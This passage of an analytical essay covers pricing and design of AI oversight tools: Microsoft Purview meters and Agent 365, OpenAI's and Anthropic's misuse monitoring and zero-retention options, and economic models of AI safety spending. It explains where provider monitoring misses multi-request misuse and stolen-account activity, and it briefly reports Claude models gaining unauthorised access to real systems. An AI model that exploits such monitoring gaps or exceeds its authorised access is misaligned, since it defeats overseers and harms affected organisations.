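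The charge for records is tiny. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff who each send 30 requests to ChatGPT on each of 21 working days. That makes 630,000 records a month, which cost $9.45, or about one cent per employee. Nobody would choose Copilot over ChatGPT to save a cent. Microsoft's other meters could matter more, as the monthly bill for the same company shows:

| Function for non-Microsoft AI | Price in 2025 | If it covered all 630,000 requests |
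|---|---|---|
| Audit records | $15 per million records | $9.45 |
| Protecting sensitive data in transit | $0.50 per 10,000 requests | $31.50 |
| Scanning messages for hate, violence and similar content | $500 per million text records | $1,260 |
| Detecting risky behaviour by staff | $25 per 10,000 events | $1,575 |

The scanning figure assumes four text records of up to 1,000 characters per request. Together, the four functions would cost about $2,900 a month, or just under $3 per employee. A company could spend less by covering only some departments. Microsoft's *purview billing models* confirms that these charges do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, though a customer may still need an expensive per-user licence to use some of the functions with Copilot.

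Microsoft defends the meters on grounds of cost. RudraMitra argues that Purview's per-user prices suited a time when data stayed close to the people who used it, but that traffic through networks and AI applications varies with computing and should be priced by use. A further argument for treating Copilot differently is that its customers pay Microsoft, which can put part of that money towards logging, whereas a company that buys ChatGPT pays OpenAI and Microsoft bears the cost of storing the records. Purview also meters some functions for data in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, so the meters do not apply only to competitors' products.

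The cost argument does not easily explain why Microsoft charges for records from ChatGPT but not from Copilot. An employee who sends 30 requests a day creates about as many records with either one. If volume drove the charge, Microsoft would meter both, or allow both a free amount. In *When Is Purview Pay-as-You-Go?*, an analysis for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, Miller (2026) found that Microsoft meters almost all of the services in question only when customers use them with non-Microsoft systems. Copilot customers avoid these charges and the dedicated effort that Miller said is needed to control them.

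Microsoft extended the distinction in April 2026, when it began charging by usage to detect risky prompts in other companies' AI applications, according to a notice to administrators, Microsoft's *MC1242784* (2026). Detection for Copilot remained included in the customer's existing licence. A company without an Azure subscription has to set one up or lose the feature for every AI application except Microsoft's. The cost of storing records could justify the $9.45, but Copilot's advantage comes mainly from the more expensive functions and the default settings.

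ChatGPT Enterprise customers already have compliance logs from OpenAI. They pay Microsoft to keep ChatGPT records alongside those of email and Copilot, where their security staff already look.

### What Agent 365 includes

Microsoft launched Agent 365 on 1 May 2026 to let companies monitor and control AI agents. Some agents act with the access rights of the employee using them, while others have their own accounts, such as an agent that answers all employees' questions about holidays and pay. *Microsoft 365 E7 and Agent 365 are now generally available* (carolinestanford, 2026) lists the price as $15 per user per month. The $99 E7 suite also includes Agent 365, along with Copilot, the E5 office and security plan, and Entra Suite, a set of tools for controlling logins and network access.

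Customers with any Microsoft cloud subscription get some of the controls without buying Agent 365. Microsoft's FAQ divides them as follows, in condensed form:

| | No Agent 365 licence needed | Agent 365 licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | An identity for each agent, a registry, discovery of AI on staff computers | A map of how agents connect, syncing of agents from other platforms |
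| Following their use | Basic usage figures | Advanced usage figures |
| Managing them | Approving, reassigning, blocking and deleting agents; blocking unsanctioned agents on staff computers | Automatic rules for agents' life cycles, limits on their tools, policy templates |
| Keeping records | Audit logs and legal searches of agent activity | Audit logs and legal searches of agent activity |
| Preventing harm | None listed | Data loss prevention, access conditions, threat detection and blocking |

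An administrator can therefore stop an agent for free once somebody knows it is misbehaving, but the customer pays for tools that detect misbehavior or stop it automatically. This split is reasonable for a company with five agents and one person who knows them all, but with thousands of agents nobody could use the free stop button in time.

At least one of the features listed as needing no Agent 365 licence, and probably two, still require a different, expensive licence. In the same FAQ, Microsoft says that its security software, Defender, does not detect agents on staff computers unless the customer has E5, and that its device-management software cannot control them on Windows without E5. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's November announcements, likewise found that discovering these agents requires one of the more advanced Defender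 plans.

Audit logs appear on both lists, and Microsoft does not explain why. Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026* (2026) still lists them as free, while its product page includes "audit and logging" among Agent 365's features. The standard audit log records conversations with Copilot Studio agents and, according to Topedia Blog's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), administrators' changes such as publishing or removing an agent. The licence may add records of what agents do when nobody is talking to them, since Microsoft warns that customers without Agent 365 may have limited visibility of agents working with their own access. A company that needs those records should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing whether they require the licence, because it would otherwise discover any gap only during an investigation.

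Unlike the Purview meters, the $15 price doesn't depend on who made the agent. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others would get identities in its login system, so customers could set access rules for them and cut them off. But the free registry favours Microsoft's own agents in a smaller way, because a company can see all its agents on Microsoft's platforms in one list without paying but needs the licence to sync agents from Amazon into it.

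Customers had registered more than 50 million agents by November. Since registering an agent can be free, the figure doesn't show how many customers pay.

### A licence that needs another licence

When Agent 365 launched, customers could buy it without holding another Microsoft licence. A month later Microsoft added a licence requirement, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 prerequisites*. From 1 June 2026, enterprise customers could buy it only for staff who had an E5 licence. Frontline workers needed a package of security and compliance tools, and small firms needed the Business Premium plan.

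Microsoft contradicted itself about the change in its FAQ of 1 June, telling customers in one place that Agent 365 had no prerequisite and a few pages later that they must have E5. In Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 3 June 2026* (2026), the first answer no longer appeared in its old place. schneider.im's *Microsoft Agent 365* reports that on 15 June Microsoft widened the rule to accept customers who had both its Defender and Purview suites instead of E5. Customers with signed contracts can keep the old terms until renewal.

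Microsoft's reason is that Agent 365 relies on functions in the other licences, and that customers should know this before they buy. This has some merit, since a company that bought threat hunting for its agents without the software that collects the evidence might wrongly believe it was protected. But Microsoft could have warned customers instead, as it did in its earlier answer. According to its FAQ, if a customer combined Agent 365 with the cheaper E3 plan and Entra Suite, only selected functions would fail to work fully, including some threat detection and the control of agents on staff computers. The new rule stops such a customer from buying the functions that would work.

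It also raises the minimum price considerably. Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts E5 at $60 per user per month and Copilot at $30. A customer with none of these products would pay $75 per user for E5 and Agent 365, or $105 with Copilot. The E7 suite includes all three products and Entra Suite for $99. A company already paying $75 can add Copilot for another $24 by moving to E7, which is less than Copilot costs alone. The rule for Agent 365 brings customers close to the price of Microsoft's most expensive suite, whether or not Microsoft intended this.

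Some people who use AI at work cannot get the controls. In an example in Microsoft's FAQ, a company has 5,000 staff with E3 and Copilot, 1,000 with E5, and 2,500 frontline workers with the required package. It can license Agent 365 for the E5 staff and the frontline workers, but not for the 5,000 Copilot users.

By contrast, Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026) reported on 2 December that new standalone versions of Copilot no longer require any other Microsoft 365 subscription. It mentioned no change to Agent 365. A large company can now buy Copilot alone, but it must have E5 or the two security suites before it can buy the full controls over its agents.

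### Nine dollars or fifteen thousand

For the company with 1,000 staff, records of 630,000 ChatGPT requests cost about $9 a month. Agent 365 for everyone would cost $15,000 a month, about 1,600 times as much, not including E5.

The audit records help someone reconstruct events later, while Agent 365 can prevent some of them. If a sales agent started copying salary files to an outside address, an audit record might show which files it had opened. With the Agent 365 licence, the company could set rules that stop the agent from sharing data labelled confidential, limit which tools it can use, or block its access when its behaviour looks risky. Microsoft's *MC1280556* adds monitoring for risky or non-compliant behaviour by agents. The $15,000 is worth paying if these controls would save the company more than that each month. That depends on how many agents it has and what they can reach, so a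 company whose staff only chat with an assistant would get little for the money.

The company might not have to pay for all 1,000 people. In a later version of the FAQ, Microsoft requires licences for staff who let agents use their access rights, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of any agent with its own access rights. If 150 staff delegated their access and ten others looked after agents, the bill would be $2,400. But in the same FAQ, Microsoft also requires a licence for anyone who interacts with an agent that uses the premium functions, which could include every employee who asks the holiday agent a question. Microsoft recommends broad coverage and admits that customers have limited ways to see who interacts with which agent. A cautious company may therefore license everyone to avoid breaking its contract.

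The per-user price has one advantage over Amazon's meter. A single licence covers all the agents an employee uses or manages, with no fixed limit, so a company saves nothing by leaving some of those agents unwatched. But the price tracks the size of the workforce more closely than the cost of the service. A customer pays the same for an employee who sponsors one agent as for one who sponsors a thousand, though watching the thousand must take far more computing. Microsoft defends charging per user by saying that every agent is associated with a person and that companies find the model familiar and predictable. Neither reason has much to do with cost, and vendors of single sign-on could defend their surcharges in the same way.

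Microsoft had not changed the $15 or $99 price in its later FAQs, though it has moved individual features into and out of paid licensing. Some of Defender's protections for agents were free while Microsoft was testing them, until it changed their licensing on 1 July. Digital Matters noted that in November Microsoft gave more customers the basic figures on agents' use without an Agent 365 licence. Microsoft could make a larger change to its pricing. Before the launch, Directions on Microsoft had heard that the company might combine a fee per user with usage charges, and Microsoft says in its FAQ that Agent 365 has no consumption-based costs "yet".

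## 2026: misuse monitoring by the provider and exemptions from it

OpenAI and Anthropic check their customers' traffic for misuse and include the checks in the price of the service. OpenAI uses automated tools and human reviewers, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Only selected business customers can be exempted from part of this monitoring, and a company that wants either provider to stop keeping its prompts has to apply for an exemption. Microsoft, by contrast, charges companies $15 per user a month to let them monitor their own AI agents.

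### Who can get an exemption

OpenAI offers approved API customers two ways to keep their content out of its 30-day abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets them use features that store data, such as saved conversations, while zero data retention (ZDR) turns off some of that storage. Anthropic has granted ZDR on similar terms, but it still kept the results from its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for harm, to enforce its usage policy.

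Neither company's documentation lists a price for ZDR, and each company chooses who gets it, so a fraudster cannot simply buy it. The closest published charge is OpenAI's fee for data residency, which lets customers choose the region where OpenAI stores their content. The fee adds 10% to the bill for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Customers that choose a region outside the United States must also have approval for an exemption or for one of OpenAI's restricted forms of retention. But the fee also applies to the American region, where customers need no such approval, so it appears to be a charge for location.

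### Why checking one request at a time misses some misuse

A classifier can check a single request in a moment, and the provider can then delete the text. This works well when the request is plainly harmful, but some misuse consists of requests that look ordinary on their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and which security tools would detect it. A researcher might ask either question, but together they may suggest that somebody is planning an attack.

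Stolen accounts raise a similar problem, because an intruder with an employee's password may send requests that would be unremarkable from another employee. A monitoring system can recognise the change only if it has a record of how the account was used before. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company had seen involved stolen or misused business credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. One AI agent handed tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

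To find such patterns, a monitoring system has to keep some information from earlier requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping something over time. Under ZDR, the provider has promised to keep almost nothing. It could keep only the classifier's results, as Anthropic did, but a request that looks harmless gets a harmless result, which omits the details that would connect it to another request.

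### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began keeping all prompts to them and their responses for 30 days. The two share one underlying model. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same 30-day rule to their successors, including Fable 5.2, released in November.

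The rule changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it affected only organisations with ZDR. They could keep ZDR for older models, or turn on retention in a separate workspace and use the new models there. A law firm might use Fable for its marketing and an older Claude model for its clients' files. The rule also applied to customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, although the cloud company held the stored data.

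By default, nobody at Anthropic could read this data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

These limits did not satisfy many regulated businesses. A bank or hospital that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts with them. Anthropic also heard from firms bound by rules on who may see legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and those rules would usually exclude an Anthropic reviewer. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models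 and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them.

Willing also writes that storing the data would violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That seems too strong as a general claim, because European companies lawfully use many suppliers that store their data. The Next Web more cautiously calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a real commercial risk, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar policy.

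### Two offers in two weeks

OpenAI, by contrast, promised on 19 August to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios contrasted the two companies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was among the first to test the system.

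Thirteen days later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR. Anthropic also announced a new model, Fable 5.1, and a 75% cut in the charge for text that Claude has already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that this could become the standard way to launch a model, and that a more intelligent model might no longer be enough unless the provider also addressed customers' concerns.

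The two designs are alike in most respects:

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who holds the keys | The customer can hold a key without which OpenAI cannot read the records | The customer can hold the keys |
| Who sees an alert | The customer sees it in full; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer |
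| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI; the customer can appeal | The customer's staff review the alert; Anthropic's usage policy still applies |
| Who pays | OpenAI has announced no separate fee; the customer provides the storage | Anthropic charges nothing; the customer pays its cloud provider |

Under either system, software still reads the customer's text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, notes that OpenAI's promise applies to its personnel and does not stop automated systems from processing the content. When a classifier or a sampling rule selects an exchange, OpenAI's system encrypts it and writes it to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and the record's location. Anthropic had asked to keep data for the same 30 days, so the June rule and OpenAI's "zero retention"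 differ mainly in who holds the records.

Customers that supply their own encryption key to Anthropic can check some of this themselves. According to Anthropic, the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The customer can see when Anthropic used the key, but would have to trust Anthropic about what the software did with the decrypted text.

The designs differ most in what happens after the system finds something. OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate in its own records and choose which of them to share in an appeal. Anthropic sends its alerts, which it calls Safety Cases, to the customer, whose own staff handle them. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention sending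 copies to its own employees.

This matters when the customer and the public have different interests. A bank will want to stop an intruder who is using its account, but it may be slower to act, or prefer to keep the matter quiet, if an employee is using the account to attack another company. OpenAI could suspend the account in either case. Anthropic has not given up that power, and during the temporary ZDR arrangement it continued to enforce its usage policy on all traffic, partly through classifiers that check requests as they arrive. But those classifiers look at one request at a time, so only the bank might know about a pattern that emerges over several weeks.

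Neither announcement covers how well the system can connect activity across two customers when each holds its own records. Linking a single customer's accounts should be easier because all the records are in one place.

Before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia said that ZDR shifts the burden of investigating misuse to the customer. Large banks already employ people to do this work. A company without a security department would receive the same alerts but might not study them closely, just as few Microsoft customers studied their mailbox logs in detail.

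### Why the monitoring is free

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and using it doesn't change API prices. A customer that stores its own records pays its cloud provider for storing, reading and writing the data, and for moving it out of the cloud account.

These charges are probably tiny compared with the cost of the model. Suppose a company sends Fable 5.1 a billion tokens of text in a month and gets 100 million back. At the prices Axios gives, $10 per million tokens in and $50 per million out, it would pay $15,000 before any discounts. At four characters a token, the text would take up about 4.4 gigabytes. If storing a gigabyte for a month cost 10 cents and transferring it out once cost another 10 cents, the company would pay 88 cents. Even if charges for reading and writing made that total fifty times larger, it would be only $44. Setting up the storage and having someone investigate the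 alerts would cost far more.

Anthropic could probably charge banks for EFS, because they need it to use the best Claude models on confidential work. The monopolist in Mussa and Rosen's model would do so. But a fee would bring in little compared with what a large bank spends on the models, and OpenAI had just offered similar customers a way to keep ZDR. If a fee led a bank to move its work to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose the whole $15,000 in the example.

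The ordinary monitoring that covers customers without an exemption would be hard to sell because it mainly protects other people. Suppose it costs $2 a month per customer, saves the customer $1 in expected losses from stolen accounts, and saves other people $10. No customer would buy it for $2. If the provider includes it, it can raise its price by $1, because the service is worth that much more to the customer. The provider will willingly cover the other $1 if the monitoring saves it more than that in lawsuits, lost sales and damage to its reputation.

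A provider's own models also put its reputation at risk. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If an agent does this while working for a customer, people will blame the provider as well as the customer. Both companies therefore want their monitoring to catch people with bad intentions and agents that go beyond what their users asked for.

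Some customers might pay for this monitoring because they worry about their agents too. Anthropic says companies that already monitor employees for misconduct now want help monitoring agents. Pogorelec reports that customers can feed Safety Cases into the software they use to collect security alerts. Microsoft's paid Agent 365 includes similar threat detection. Anthropic or OpenAI could keep basic alerts free and later sell a more detailed version, but neither has announced plans to do so.

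### What the companies have delivered

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September, within the month it had promised, according to Convective. It has also published the promised technical white paper. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" separately from ordinary ZDR. Approval for ZDR alone therefore may not mean that the new monitoring covers a customer's traffic.

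The documentation also allows OpenAI, with written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's content, encrypted, on its own infrastructure. Under this arrangement, called Private Retention, OpenAI's staff may not review the content unless the law requires it. If OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severely risky activity, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which allows it to keep content its classifiers flag and let its staff read it. It is sensible for the exemption to be weakest for customers that OpenAI has reason to suspect, but a hospital that promises its patients zero retention should know that OpenAI can change the terms.

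Anthropic took longer, almost twelve weeks from announcement to launch. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the launch of EFS on 23 November, and Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported the next day that the first customers had it. Anthropic met its promise of an autumn release, but EFS is still a public beta, meaning a version released for testing. It works on Anthropic's own API and through Amazon and Google. On Amazon's Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come, and her list of supported products leaves out the Claude Enterprise chat plan, which Anthropic had included in its September announcement.

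According to Anthropic, EFS customers cannot submit large batches of requests for later processing or run agents on its managed service. On the models covered by the 30-day rule, a customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, which make Claude reply in a fixed format that other programs can read. A bank that depends on any of these functions must rebuild part of its system or leave that work on ordinary retention.

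Access is also limited. Under Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), organisations apply so that the company can confirm they are eligible, and applying does not guarantee access. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Small firms with equally confidential files had much less influence. The June retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. EFS has no fee, but in practice a business may have to be fairly large or specialised to qualify.

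### Did competition weaken the safeguard?

Anthropic had called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, and had warned that the rule would be risky if competitors did not follow. A competitor publicly declined to follow, and within two weeks Anthropic offered its customers a way to avoid the rule. On this reading, Anthropic tried to make its most capable models safer, and its rival used the inconvenience to win business.

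The temporary ZDR arrangement is the best evidence for this view. From 1 September until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without the monitoring that Anthropic itself said effective detection requires. Anthropic extended the arrangement to Fable 5.2 when it released that model on 9 November, two weeks before EFS reached its first customers. The danger was limited because the exemption covered only internal business applications, whose users were mostly employees of known companies. But someone using a stolen business account could also avoid monitoring, and Anthropic had cited stolen business accounts as one of the reasons for the rule.

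The design of EFS is harder to attribute to OpenAI. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of America's largest banks spent months working on it with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so they must have started well before OpenAI's preview on 19 August. Anthropic would probably have offered something like EFS anyway, because banks that couldn't accept the June rule were not buying its best models for confidential work. OpenAI's offer may have affected the timing more, by making it costly for Anthropic to keep those customers waiting until November.

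The assessment also depends on which earlier arrangement the new systems are compared with. Before June, both companies checked ZDR customers' requests one at a time. Compared with that, EFS and Private Safety Processing add monitoring where there was little, without giving the provider's staff access to the text. Customers that would have stayed on older models to avoid the June rule can now use the new ones under closer monitoring than before. Compared with the June rule, EFS gives up review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Customers' staff can do this too, and will understand their own business better, but they can't learn from attacks on other companies as Anthropic's reviewers could, because they see only their own company's cases.

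So the second reading, that competition and customer pressure produced a safeguard that also protects privacy, fits the finished systems better than it fits the situation in autumn 2026. It assumes that the new monitoring catches about as much as the old, which outsiders cannot easily check. Gogia thought the approach was entirely feasible and that verifying it would be the hard part. Customers will notice too many false alarms, because their staff have to deal with them, but they may never find out that the system missed an attack on somebody else. A provider competing for their business therefore has more reason to reduce false alarms than misses.

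## 2019 to 2026: does competition raise or lower spending on AI safety?

Competition over zero data retention changed what OpenAI and Anthropic offered within two weeks. Its effect on AI companies' overall safety spending is less clear. Some published models of competition predict more spending and others predict less, mainly because they assume different things about whether safety work slows a company down and when the company agrees on prices with its customers. Most also assume that customers can tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one, which public tests have only recently begun to help them do.

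### Racing to be first

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote in 2019, began with the conditions under which a market rewards safety. The company has to know how safe its product is, and customers have to know and care. Customers will then pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it. Lawsuits, regulators and the company's reputation add to the pressure. A company certain to be the first to build a new system would therefore spend something on making it safe.

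Competition can reduce safety testing if the first company to launch earns the most. Suppose two companies are building similar systems, each plans six months of testing, and each has an even chance of launching first. One cuts its testing to four months to get ahead, so the other does the same. Their chances are even again, but both systems have had two months less testing. Both companies might have preferred to keep to six months, but neither could rely on the other to do so. Askell and colleagues compare this to a price war, which also hurts the companies but benefits their customers. Cutting safety testing leaves the public worse off too.

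Drug companies also profit from launching early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. AI companies in 2019 faced few rules written for AI, and their customers couldn't inspect a neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software.

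The argument assumes that being first is an advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and see what customers want, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. A leader that is far ahead also has less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues therefore offered an analysis of pessimistic scenarios rather than a forecast.

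Events in 2026 fit the theory only partly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. A company that cared only about being first would not have slowed down. But the incidents had probably given both companies more to lose by carrying on, and because both slowed down, neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by slowing alone.

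### A weak rule that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how companies in one supply chain share safety work, rather than how rivals race. A provider builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. They agree how to split the revenue, the provider does some safety work, and then the specialist adds more. Customers pay in proportion to the final level of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it all to one company.

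Suppose each point of safety brings in $100, the two companies split the revenue equally, and adding x points costs either of them $100x². Each company adds 0.25 points, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety totals 0.5 points, and each company receives $25, spends $6.25 and keeps $18.75.

A regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the market already provides. The provider can then stop its safety work and leave the specialist to meet the rule. The specialist adds all 0.49 points at a cost of $24.01, receives $24.50 and keeps 49 cents, which is still better than not selling. The provider collects $24.50 and spends nothing on safety, which falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

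A lower floor can reduce safety more. At 0.38, the provider still gains by stopping work, because it would earn $19 instead of $18.75, and safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect. Without a floor, stopping work would cut the product's safety to 0.25 and the provider's income to $12.50. The provider keeps working to avoid that loss, and the floor protects it from most of that loss.

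Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever the two companies share revenue, some floor below the market level will backfire if it applies only to the specialist. Rules that apply to both companies can do much better. If the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company receives $50, spends $25 and keeps $25. Safety doubles, and both earn more than they did without regulation. They would not spend this much voluntarily, because each pays the whole cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

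### Bargaining over a safer model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition among the provider's customers and finds no such backfiring. One provider sells access to a model to several rival firms, which in Tsoy's example are travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. Agencies therefore want a safer model, and the provider can charge them more for one.

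The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally competes with the other agencies for travellers. The provider's bargaining power, φ, is the share it gets of what the agency gains from using the model.

The safety of an agency's chatbot is k + n^ρ. Here k is the amount of safety data from the agency and n is the amount from the provider, including one unit that represents the model's safety before any extra training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data transfers to the agency's work. When ρ is 0.5, a hundred units from the provider contribute as much safety as ten of the agency's own, but the provider's units help every agency.

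Accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to the cost of each sale, a formula that Gordon and Loeb also used for security breaches. An agency adds data until another unit would cost as much as it saves, which gives

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of the agency's data, and A measures how much its profit falls when its cost per sale rises. Each agency in effect has a safety target, k_m, and makes up the difference if the provider falls short of it.

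If the m agencies pay by subscription and still add some data of their own, the provider chooses

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)),

where λ_p is its own price per unit of data. If the provider and the agencies could coordinate to maximise their joint profit, φ would drop out of the formula. The provider's level is therefore φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the coordinated one. With bargaining power and transferability both at 0.5, that is 0.5², or a quarter.

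To see what this costs, take 20 agencies with a safety target of 12 and suppose that everyone pays $1,000 for a unit of data:

| | Provider decides alone | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level, n | 25 | 100 |
| Provider's spending | $24,000 | $99,000 |
| Data each agency adds | 7 units | 2 units |
| Spending by all 20 agencies | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Total spending | $164,000 | $139,000 |
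| Safety of each chatbot | 12 | 12 |

The provider's underinvestment wastes $25,000 but leaves the chatbots just as safe. Going from 25 units to 100 would cost the provider $75,000 and save the agencies $100,000. Because the provider has only half the bargaining power, it could raise its fees by only $50,000. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the extra work, but nobody arranges this because each agency negotiates separately.

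Charging by the token, which is how developers usually pay to use models through an API, makes the shortfall worse. A token fee raises the cost of each sale, so an agency that pays more also loses business to its rivals. Tsoy measures how similar the agencies' products are on a substitutability scale from 0 to 1. With two agencies and substitutability of 0.5, every dollar the provider collects costs an agency about $1.07, and the provider's level falls to about 22% of the coordinated level. With 20 agencies, the figures are $1.28 and 15%.

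If there are enough agencies, or the provider's data is cheap enough, the provider passes the agencies' target and they add nothing. Under subscription fees its level is then

n = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ)).

In this case the chatbots are only as safe as the provider makes them, so any underinvestment makes them less safe. With 20 agencies and the same values of 0.5, the provider would spend more than is best for the industry's joint profit, but less than is best for the industry and travellers combined.

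### Why only one of the models backfires

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Either the costs or the order of bargaining alone seems enough to explain it.

In Tsoy's model, each unit of data costs the same, so an agency makes up the provider's whole shortfall even without regulation. In the example, a regulatory floor of 11 units would change nothing because the agencies already aim for 12. A floor of 14 would make each agency add nine units instead of seven. In the other model, the specialist's costs rise steeply, and it makes up none of the provider's shortfall until a regulator forces it to.

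Laufer and colleagues also fix the revenue split before anyone does safety work, so a provider that leaves the work to the specialist still collects its full share. Tsoy's agencies bargain after the provider has done its part. If the provider leaves them more to do, they gain less from the model and pay a lower fee. Bargaining after the provider's work would probably stop the floor from backfiring, even with steeply rising costs.

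Large customers of AI companies are more like Tsoy's agencies, since they negotiate over models that already exist. A small developer pays the list price, no matter how much safety work it still has to do on the model. A weak rule that covers only the companies using AI may therefore be riskier when most of those companies are small.

Tsoy also considers rules for the provider. If a regulator required 100 units in the example, the agencies would cut their own data to two units each. The chatbots would be no safer, but the industry would save $25,000. A very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market. Moving part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider would change only the fee, because the provider would charge them for it.

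### More rivals, smaller budgets

Tsoy's model gives two results for competition among customers. In one, with β at 1 and substitutability at 0.5, an agency with 19 rivals aims for about half as much safety as an agency with one rival. The agency with 19 rivals sells fewer trips, so it has less to lose from accidents and less reason to spend money preventing them.

Competition shrinks each agency's budget, but each still spends more than the group would choose if it acted as a cartel. This is because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from the others. With two agencies, each aims about 15% above the level that would maximise their joint profit. With 20, each aims for 2.7 times that level.

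Tsoy's main model has one provider. In a brief extension to several, competition lowers their fees but leaves their safety spending unchanged. A customer that can go elsewhere gets a discount, but the discount does not depend on what the provider has spent on safety, so another dollar of safety work earns the provider as much as before. This assumes that switching providers is costly, because otherwise they would compete away their profits.

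Customers might also switch to an open-weight model. If all 20 agencies switched, and the model had only the baseline unit of safety, each would have to add 11 units. The chatbots would be as safe as before, but the agencies would spend $220,000 in total. If a commercial provider had been doing all the safety work, the agencies would generally also end up with less safety.

None of this disproves the argument about racing. Tsoy's model doesn't include time, so safety work never delays a launch. It also assumes that more safety work never makes an AI system less useful. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and focuses on smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

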